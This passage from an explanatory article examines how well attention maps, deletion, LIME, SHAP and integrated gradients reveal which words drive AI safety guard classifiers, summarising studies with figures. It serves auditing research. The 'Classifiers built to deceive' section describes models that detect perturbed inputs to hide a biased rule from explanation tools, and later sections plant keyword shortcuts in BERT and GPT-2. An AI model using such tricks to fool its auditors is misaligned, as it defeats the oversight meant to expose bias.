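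If "kill" has a weight of 0.6 there, its value vector is multiplied by 0.6 before it is added to one mixture. This doesn't mean that "kill" accounts for 60 percent of the verdict, because the vector may be close to zero, or what it adds may have no effect in later layers. In the upper layers, the vector at the position of "kill" also carries information from the words around it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of this research, mentions that BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights, so one head may concentrate on "kill" while another concentrates on the question mark.

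### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention explains predictions, mostly using classifiers simpler than today's guards. A recurrent network reads the text in order, carrying a running memory, and produces a vector h for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

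Here θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of deleting each word. It used a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On movie reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were below 0.15. Agreement was much higher (about 0.65 with gradients on both tasks) when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately.

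They then changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and nothing else. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one scathing movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the review a 1 percent chance of being positive in both cases.

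This can happen when the recurrent network spreads the negative evidence evenly across the words. Suppose θ · h is −4.6 for every word, including "was". Since the attention weights add up to 1, the weighted average is −4.6 whatever the weights are, and the probability is always 1 percent. Real classifiers don't spread the evidence this evenly, but the more evenly they spread it, the less the weights affect the probability.

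Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception, since shuffling the attention weights considerably changed the predictions for positive cases. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records strongly indicate diabetes. A guard that relies on a single alarming word might behave similarly, in which case its attention weights would be more informative than usual.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased weights instead of rearranging them. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Erasing the largest weight usually had more effect, but in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. This is surprising because the attention layer in these classifiers typically covered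 ten sentences or fewer. The likely explanation is redundancy, as with the toy guard's two keywords. If several sentences of a question are about sports, the classifier can recognize the topic without any one of them.

They also erased weights one at a time until the decision changed. This often took more erasures when they started with the largest weights than when they started with the weights that had the largest gradients. In every classifier that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Transformers mix information between words at every layer, so attention maps may be a poor guide to which words a transformer-based safety classifier depends on.

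Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. In their own experiments, they first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. They dropped the news tasks because rearranging weights that a classifier doesn't need reveals little.

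Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights, and this worked. On movie reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average distance of 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.69. So Jain and Wallace's main finding held despite the objection, although training could not move the weights as far from the original as the text-by-text search had.

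Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention came from testing whether the weights are useful in a different model. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation and forced it to use weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
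| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most helpful on both tasks, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. However, an auditor wants to know which words a particular guard's verdict depends on, and a word can be good evidence in general yet make no difference to that verdict. Attention alone can't identify the words that do, since the networks with different weights made nearly identical predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to anyone seeking a single faithful explanation in attention weights. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them, which seems right for guards too.

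### Deleting one word at a time

The most direct test is to delete a word and measure the change in the verdict score:

$$D_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x is the prompt and the second term is the score without word i. A positive D means the word pushed the guard toward "unsafe". Researchers also call this method leave-one-out or occlusion. A 20-word prompt takes 21 runs of the guard, and the results don't depend on a path or on random samples.

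Word deletion can miss words that are redundant, as in the administrator's question, where both of the toy guard's keywords get a score of 0. The problem also occurs in practice. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) compared several ways of finding the words that simple classifiers use. Removing words one by one did poorly on decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

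### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed to remove many words at once, in random combinations. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows for a prompt:

1. Make several thousand copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the guard on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
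4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which words are present.

The coefficients of the formula are the words' attributions. If z is a copy and z_i is 1 when word i is still there and 0 when it isn't, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where f is the guard's score, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only a limited number of words, such as ten, to have a coefficient other than zero.

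LIME revealed keyword dependence in a classifier that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The classifier was 94 percent accurate on test data, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3 percent accurate. After the researchers removed many such words from the training data by hand, accuracy rose to 69.0 percent on the web pages but fell to 88.6 percent on the original test. The web page test doesn't rely on LIME, and its result is consistent with the classifier having depended on these words.

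LIME can also fail when the guard's score depends on combinations of words, because no linear formula will then fit the scores of the copies well. The auditor can detect this failure from the large error in the fit, and should then not trust the coefficients.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. The players are now the words, and the payoff is the verdict score. In their method, SHAP, a word's attribution is its average contribution over all subsets of the other words:

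$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all M words in the prompt, and f(S) is the guard's score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i if we add the words in random order.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from the features, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the actual score, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution can't fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every subset of features. LIME with its usual settings violates the first property, the third or both.

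A prompt of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so software estimates SHAP values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, the version for models whose inner workings are unknown, fits a linear formula as LIME does but with different weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

Here |z| is the number of words left in the copy. LIME gives the most weight to copies that are nearly complete. Kernel SHAP gives equally large weights to copies missing one word and copies with only one word left. With 20 words, each of these copies gets almost 50,000 times the weight of a copy with ten words left.

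### The toy guard again

Only four combinations matter for the administrator's question, because the toy guard's output depends on just its two keywords. The table below also includes a second guard, which flags a prompt only if both keywords are present.

| Keywords left in the prompt | Score, toy guard (one keyword is enough) | Score, second guard (needs both) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
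| "kill" only | 1 | 0 |
| "attack" only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the toy guard, adding "kill" raises the score by 1 if the prompt has neither keyword and doesn't change it if the prompt already has "attack". The two cases are equally likely when words are added in a random order, so SHAP gives "kill" 0.5. An unweighted LIME fit also gives "kill" 0.5, because the average score is 1 with the word and 0.5 without it. By symmetry, both methods give "attack" 0.5 as well.

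| Method | Score of each keyword, toy guard | Score of each keyword, second guard |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, closer copies weighted more | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the full prompt has a weight of 1, a copy missing one keyword has 0.5, and the copy missing both has 0.1. Reducing the last weight to zero would make LIME's scores 0 and 1, the same as deletion's. So the setting σ, which users often leave at its default, can determine whether LIME detects redundant keywords.

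Unlike deletion, SHAP detects that the toy guard depends on its keywords. But it gives the same scores for the second guard, even though only the toy guard would block the question about the Python process. An auditor can tell the two guards apart by using SHAP and deletion together, because a word with a high SHAP value and a deletion score of 0 probably has a substitute elsewhere in the prompt.

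SHAP and the unweighted LIME fit agree here only because there are two keywords. If the prompt contained a third word that was also enough on its own, SHAP would give each of the three words 1/3 and LIME would give each 1/4. In a long prompt with many such words, each could look unimportant.

### Sentences with holes

All three methods rely on the guard's score for text that nobody would write. Deleting "kill" from "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I a Python process?", and a typical LIME or SHAP copy is far more damaged. The score may change because the word is missing or because the sentence is broken.

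An auditor can remove a word by cutting it out, replacing it with a special token, setting its embedding to zero, blocking the network's attention to it, or averaging the scores over likely replacements predicted by a language model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared these five options and found that some produce inputs closer to the classifier's training data than others, but that none solves the out-of-distribution problem.

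Hase and colleagues argue that this is a problem because people take an attribution to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and the classifier learned nothing about inputs of this kind. Their argument is more careful than the usual one, which is that we can't tell whether a score changed because information is missing or because the input looks strange. They reply that, for one particular trained classifier, there is no doubt that replacing the word changed the score.

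They give the example of a BERT classifier that rates the sentiment of single words. To explain a word's rating, the method replaces the word with BERT's mask token and compares the two scores. Every explanation therefore depends on the classifier's score for an input containing only the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. That score depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to initialize the network. With a different random seed, the same word could get a different attribution even if the classifier rated all real words the same way.

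Hase and colleagues propose to train the classifier on damaged text as well. For each training example, they added a copy that kept between 5 and 50 percent of the tokens, chosen at random, and had the same label as the original. This made the classifiers much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. However, retraining an existing guard this way turns it into a different guard from the one being audited. It could also encourage the fault that the auditor is looking for. If a training copy of "How do I kill my neighbor?" contains only "kill" and still has the label "unsafe", the guard learns to flag the word without any context.

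### Masking as a test of explanations

The same problem affects the word-removal tests that Aghababaei and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues used to judge integrated gradients.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show that such tests can go badly wrong when researchers use them to compare classifiers. They ranked words by integrated gradients, masked them from the highest-ranked down until the classifier's label changed, and recorded how much of the text they had to mask. Classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, were almost equally good at detecting toxicity in Wikipedia comments, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But the label stayed the same throughout the masking for only 9 percent of comments with BERT, compared with 86 percent with RoBERTa.

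About 91 percent of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. RoBERTa was therefore arguably right to keep its labels, and BERT's changes of label were probably reactions to the masks. The usual reading of these results, that RoBERTa's explanations are much less faithful, overlooks this. Masking can be a reasonable test of a guard's "unsafe" verdict, since removing the harmful part of a prompt should make it safe, but there may be no word whose removal should change a "safe" verdict.

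Masking words can produce strange scores even when an explanation ranks the right words highest. One movie classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99 percent chance of being positive. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" masked, the chance fell to 72 percent. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95 percent, although only "words" was left. Crothers and colleagues still consider masking tests useful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, but not for comparing different classifiers.

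### Classifiers built to deceive

Someone who wants to hide a classifier's bias can exploit the difference between real and damaged inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers with two parts and a switch between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model uses its biased part f for all real decisions. It uses its harmless part ψ only when the input looks like one of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce. The researchers built the switch between f and ψ by making such copies and training an ordinary classifier to distinguish the copies from real records.

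In one experiment, f labeled criminal defendants as high-risk if they were African American and as low-risk otherwise, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. Other experiments used data on crime in US communities and on German loan applicants. Slack and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP did not identify race or gender as important for any test case, even though the classifiers based every real decision on one of them.

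These datasets were tables of numbers and categories, but the trick would probably be at least as easy with text, since a prompt with missing words is simple to recognize. The trick complements the facade network of Wang and colleagues, which distorts gradients instead. An auditor who suspects this kind of deception should test the guard on natural sentences, because the biased part has to answer those. A guard that wasn't designed to deceive can also produce misleading explanations if, for instance, it learned to treat garbled text as a sign of an attack.

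### A case where deletion helped

Despite these problems, *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used a form of deletion to examine and reduce a classifier's dependence on the names of social groups. The researchers trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They also collected 25 terms, including "muslim", "jews", "gay" and "black", that had high weights for hate in a simpler classifier that assigns one weight to each word.

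To find out whether BERT relied on such terms too, they used sampling and occlusion (SOC). This method masks a word and measures the change in the score, but first it replaces the neighboring words with alternatives drawn from a language model, and it averages the result over many such replacements:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

Here p is the word or phrase, x_δ stands for the neighboring words, and s is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". Averaging over different neighbors separates the word's own effect from the effect of one particular phrase. "Jews", "islam", "muslim" and "homosexuality" were among the 20 words with the highest average scores.

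They then changed the training so that the classifier paid a penalty whenever a group name had a large attribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training error, S is the list of group names, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tried this penalty with SOC and with plain occlusion, which masks the word but leaves its neighbors unchanged. For comparison, they trained a classifier on text with the group names removed.

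As a test, they took 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names and assumed that none was hate speech, so any flagged article counted as a false alarm. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiments. The table shows both sets of results in percent.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts, Kennedy | Accuracy on news, Kennedy | F1 on Gab posts, Purohit | Accuracy on news, Purohit |
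|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 | not reported | not reported |

In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news articles from about 22 percent to 10 percent. Performance on Gab posts fell slightly, but the drop was well within the variation between training runs. The news articles were intact, so the improvement can't be an artifact of masking. The improvement is good evidence that the classifier had depended too much on group names and that lowering their attributions reduced this dependence. After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose.

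The case for the explanations is a little weaker. The list of group names came from the simpler classifier, and removing those names from the text worked almost as well on news articles as the best penalty. The classifier trained with the SOC penalty was better at detecting actual hate speech, because it could still use a group name together with its context.

Purohit and colleagues confirmed the large benefit of the plain occlusion penalty on news articles, but found a smaller benefit for SOC. When they trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront instead, accuracy on news fell from 91.9 percent with ordinary training to 90.9 percent with the SOC penalty, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported an increase from 92.3 to 95.4 percent. Purohit and colleagues didn't have time to repeat the SOC training enough times for a detailed comparison, so chance may explain some of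 the disagreement.

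## Whether attributions find a keyword that is known to matter

Attribution methods can disagree completely about how important a word is. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT classifier that rates the sentiment of movie reviews. In one sentence, the L2 norm of the gradient gives "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, LIME and gradient-times-input give it the lowest, and integrated gradients place it in between. These scores would not tell a developer whether the classifier reacts to people's names.

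The "eastwood" example can't show which method is right, because nobody knows how much that word matters to the classifier. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to depend on words they had chosen (planted keywords) and checked whether each method ranked those words first.

### How the test works

For a toxicity classifier, the simplest version of the test has five steps:

1. Choose two tokens that never occur in the data, such as #0 and #1, and add them to the classifier's vocabulary.
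2. Copy some of the training comments, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and let the token alone decide the copy's label. With #0 the label is "not toxic" and with #1 it is "toxic", whatever the comment says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20 percent larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
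4. Run both on new comments that all contain a planted token. The first classifier should get nearly all of them right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens of these comments with each attribution method and see whether the planted token comes out on top.

The fourth step confirms that the classifiers use the planted tokens. Classifiers trained on planted keywords got at least 99.7 percent of the new texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50 percent. Since nothing else in these texts predicts the label, the first group must be using the planted tokens. They were otherwise normal classifiers, with accuracy on ordinary texts at most 0.6 points lower on average. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the planted token always contradicted the text's original label, and got very similar results.

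They planted three types of shortcut:

| Type | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | Whether the text contains #0 or #1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if a third special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Which of #0 and #1 comes first, in a text that contains both |

The second and third types imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn on their own. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a movie review if it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing by itself, and the words have to be in the right order. For these two types, the researchers also put one special token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier couldn't treat every text with a strange token as a planted example.

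They judged each method by its precision. If a shortcut consists of k tokens, precision is the share of them that appear among the method's k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the set D of test texts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other types. A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The two measures are most useful together, because a precision of 0.5 on an ordered pair could mean that the method always finds one token and misses the other. The mean rank then indicates whether the missing token is ranked third or eightieth.

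### Results on toxic comments

One of the three datasets consists of Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of which are toxic. The table gives each method's precision for BERT on this dataset.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients of the log-odds, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
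| Integrated gradients of the log-odds, mask baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients of the log-odds, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, mask baseline | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability, padding baseline | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The simplest method, taking the L2 norm of the gradients, finds the planted token almost every time. The mean of the same gradients, which some researchers had preferred because the L2 norm has no sign, misses the token more often than it finds it, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which had used means, found only 12 to 13 percent of single-token shortcuts in short movie reviews.

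Integrated gradients do much worse, with precision between 0.12 and 0.69 depending on the settings and the type of shortcut. Some of these results look better by mean rank. With the log-odds and a padding baseline, the single planted token ranks third on average, so an auditor who reads the top five words would often see it. With the same settings, the token in context has a mean rank of 92, which is too low to be useful.

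The mask baseline was usually the best choice for BERT when researchers explained the log-odds. Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite when they removed top-scoring words from texts, so no baseline is correct in general, even for closely related networks. Precision on a single token also depended on the dataset. With the mask baseline and the log-odds, it was 0.69 on Wikipedia comments and 0.99 on long movie reviews.

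With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient-times-input on every dataset, and using the probability instead of the log-odds made no difference. This is probably because BERT immediately rescales the token vectors to a standard size. Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor then has almost no effect on later layers, so the intermediate points on the path add no information. If so, the attributions also don't add up to the change in the score, and the check on the total that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would have revealed the problem. Taking more steps wouldn't have helped, since results for most settings were nearly the same with 1,000 steps as with 100.

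LIME found the single token every time with 3,000 altered copies of each comment, but only 67 percent of the time with 100 copies. For the token in context, its precision was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77, which suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other. An auditor would then see a keyword but not the second word that activates it, and would expect the classifier to react to the keyword wherever it appears.

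Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind used in the dispute over attention. The ranking of the methods reversed:

| Method, LSTM on Wikipedia comments | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients of the log-odds, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
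| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Here integrated gradients perform best overall and the L2 norm performs worst. The researchers suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged. They didn't test this, and every result comes from a single training run.

A planted keyword is also unusually easy to find, because it decides the label every time and has no other meaning. In contrast, "kill" only shifts the odds and had many associations before anyone trained the guard. A method that misses planted keywords probably can't be trusted with "kill", but finding them doesn't show that it would detect a weaker dependence.

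### From BERT to current guards

No published study appears to have tested attribution methods on a current language-model guard by planting keywords. BERT has 109 million parameters and the LSTM has 5.4 million, while the guards compared by Wu and colleagues have between 0.5 billion and 20 billion. These guards also take a policy as input along with the text, and give their answer by predicting a word. The 2021 rankings therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for current guards. They show that the choice of settings can decide whether a method works, but not which settings would work for Llama Guard.

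*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still calls the planted-keyword test important because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't. Yet researchers usually evaluate new methods for language models in other ways. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports results for six models and seven prompts. It mainly measures how far the score of a fixed response falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed and how much of the score those tokens preserve on their own. Such tests depend on how the model handles text with tokens missing, so they can't replace a planted keyword.

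The test would be fairly simple to run on a guard, since the weights of many guards are free to download. A researcher could briefly fine-tune Llama Guard on prompts with planted tokens and check that it had learned the rule. The test would then show which attribution methods work on a guard of that design, but not whether the original guard depends on "kill".

Some developers already rely on attributions without such a check. *DBR* (2025) describes a way to train language classifiers to rely less on shortcuts, which it identifies as the tokens with the highest integrated gradients. It uses the gradients of the probability, which did badly for BERT in the planted-keyword test, but it combines them with an L2 norm, a combination that Bastings and colleagues didn't try. Even with a perfect attribution method, a high score alone wouldn't show that a word is a shortcut, because a good guard classifying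 "How do I build a bomb?" should depend heavily on "bomb".

### Following planted names through a language model

The closest test to one on a modern guard uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model that processes text from left to right, as Llama Guard does. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in movie reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive or negative. Real names are more realistic keywords than #0 because the model has already learned associations with them.

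The researchers then copied activations between runs on different inputs to find the parts of the network that carry a name's effect to the label. They found a few attention heads that respond to the names and push the network toward a label before it has processed the whole review.

They turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first identifies the attention heads that matter for the label, then works out how much each token contributes through them. In simplified form, the score of token i is:

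$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\,\big(x_i\, W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)\cdot d$$

The sum runs over the selected heads, where h is the head and l is its layer. A is the attention weight the head gives to token i when updating position T. The matrix W converts the token's vector x into what the head passes on, and d is the direction in the activations that separates "positive" from "negative".

Unlike a raw attention weight, this score is low when a name's vector is close to zero or doesn't affect the label. But HTA still can't separate a word's effect from that of the context already mixed into its vector.

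The researchers compared how well HTA, integrated gradients and LIME detect the planted names, and report that HTA does so effectively. They also switched off the heads that HTA identified, which reduced the classifier's reliance on the names. This is stronger evidence than a good ranking because it shows that the heads contributed to the decision. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and judging a movie review is simpler than applying a safety policy.

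### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, and every text in their test contained them. An auditor usually has neither advantage. If a guard overreacts to "sneak" but none of the auditor's prompts contains that word, no attribution method can score it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case with images. They describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner. To create such networks, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

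They confirmed the dependence with a test of sufficiency, adding the signal to other images and counting how often the network switched to that class. Networks that switched more than 85 percent of the time counted as dependent on the signal, and those that switched less than 10 percent counted as clean.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for integrated gradients on networks that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray.

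| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent network, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Clean network, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | not reported |
| Dependent and clean networks, on images with the signal | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Dependent and clean networks, on ordinary images | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The maps of the dependent network highlight the tag fairly well but miss the blur. False alarms are more worrying, because maps of the clean network also resemble the ideal map even though that network does not use the tag. In a task with photos of dogs, the similarity was 0.77 for the clean network and 0.79 for the dependent one, so the maps hardly help to tell the two networks apart. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier checks with random weights, looked best at highlighting the tag on hand X-rays (0.81) but also came closest to a false alarm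 (0.61).

The last row represents an auditor who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal in this situation. Their figures are less clear. A similarity of 0.35 is weak by their own standard, so the two networks' maps do differ. But two clean networks might differ just as much by chance, and an auditor with a single network has no second map for comparison.

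The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. Their median answer for the dependent classifier was 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible signals. The median was 4 among people who saw no explanation. The maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names in advance.

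A keyword is more like the tag than the blur, because it is visible and has a definite position, so the results are somewhat more encouraging for text guards. But a guard can also depend on properties that don't belong to any single word, such as a prompt's length, its tone, or whether it is phrased as a command. Scores for individual words would probably miss these properties, just as saliency maps missed the blur.

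In a partial reply, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that saliency maps can contain information about an unknown shortcut even when people can't see it. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that depended on an artifact, such as a small square in the corner, and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single saliency map which kind of network had produced it. They trained it on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

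With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one set of shapes, depending on the artifact, and at least 98 percent of the time on another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the second set, it was equally accurate for images that lacked the artifact and came from unrelated classes. A human observer would see no obvious difference between these maps.

So the maps contain more information than people can get out of them, but this doesn't help an auditor much. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers already knew, and all the dependent ones had the same artifact. An auditor with one guard and no suspected keyword can't build such a classifier. An auditor who already suspects a word could more easily insert it into harmless prompts and look at the verdicts.

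Cardozo and colleagues also criticized the similarity measure. In their setting, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, almost as high as a perfect explanation. Adebayo and colleagues, however, report that two random images have a similarity close to zero on their measure. The problem may come from the simple pictures or from how Cardozo and colleagues calculated similarity, and it's unclear how much it affects the X-ray results.

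### A theorem about predicting changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule didn't affect the results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee better predictions of this kind than random guessing.

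The theorem applies to every attribution method that is both linear and complete in the sense already described for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Plain gradients and LIME don't have both, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

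It also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. The second is that, for any behavior near the input, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.

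Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score stays the same when this feature changes a little" and "the score rises". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. The theorem states that any rule based only on the attributions satisfies

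$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "the score rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on attributions can guarantee better results than these two strategies.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature t, whose actual value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. Here are four possible models:

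| Score as a function of t | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 1 | Attribution | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(1 − 2t, 2t − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The score can be flat or rising near the input whether a feature's attribution is 0 or 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior near the input and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. Linearity lets them do this for one feature at a time. Two models with opposite behavior can therefore have the same attribution, and a rule that uses only the attribution can't distinguish them.

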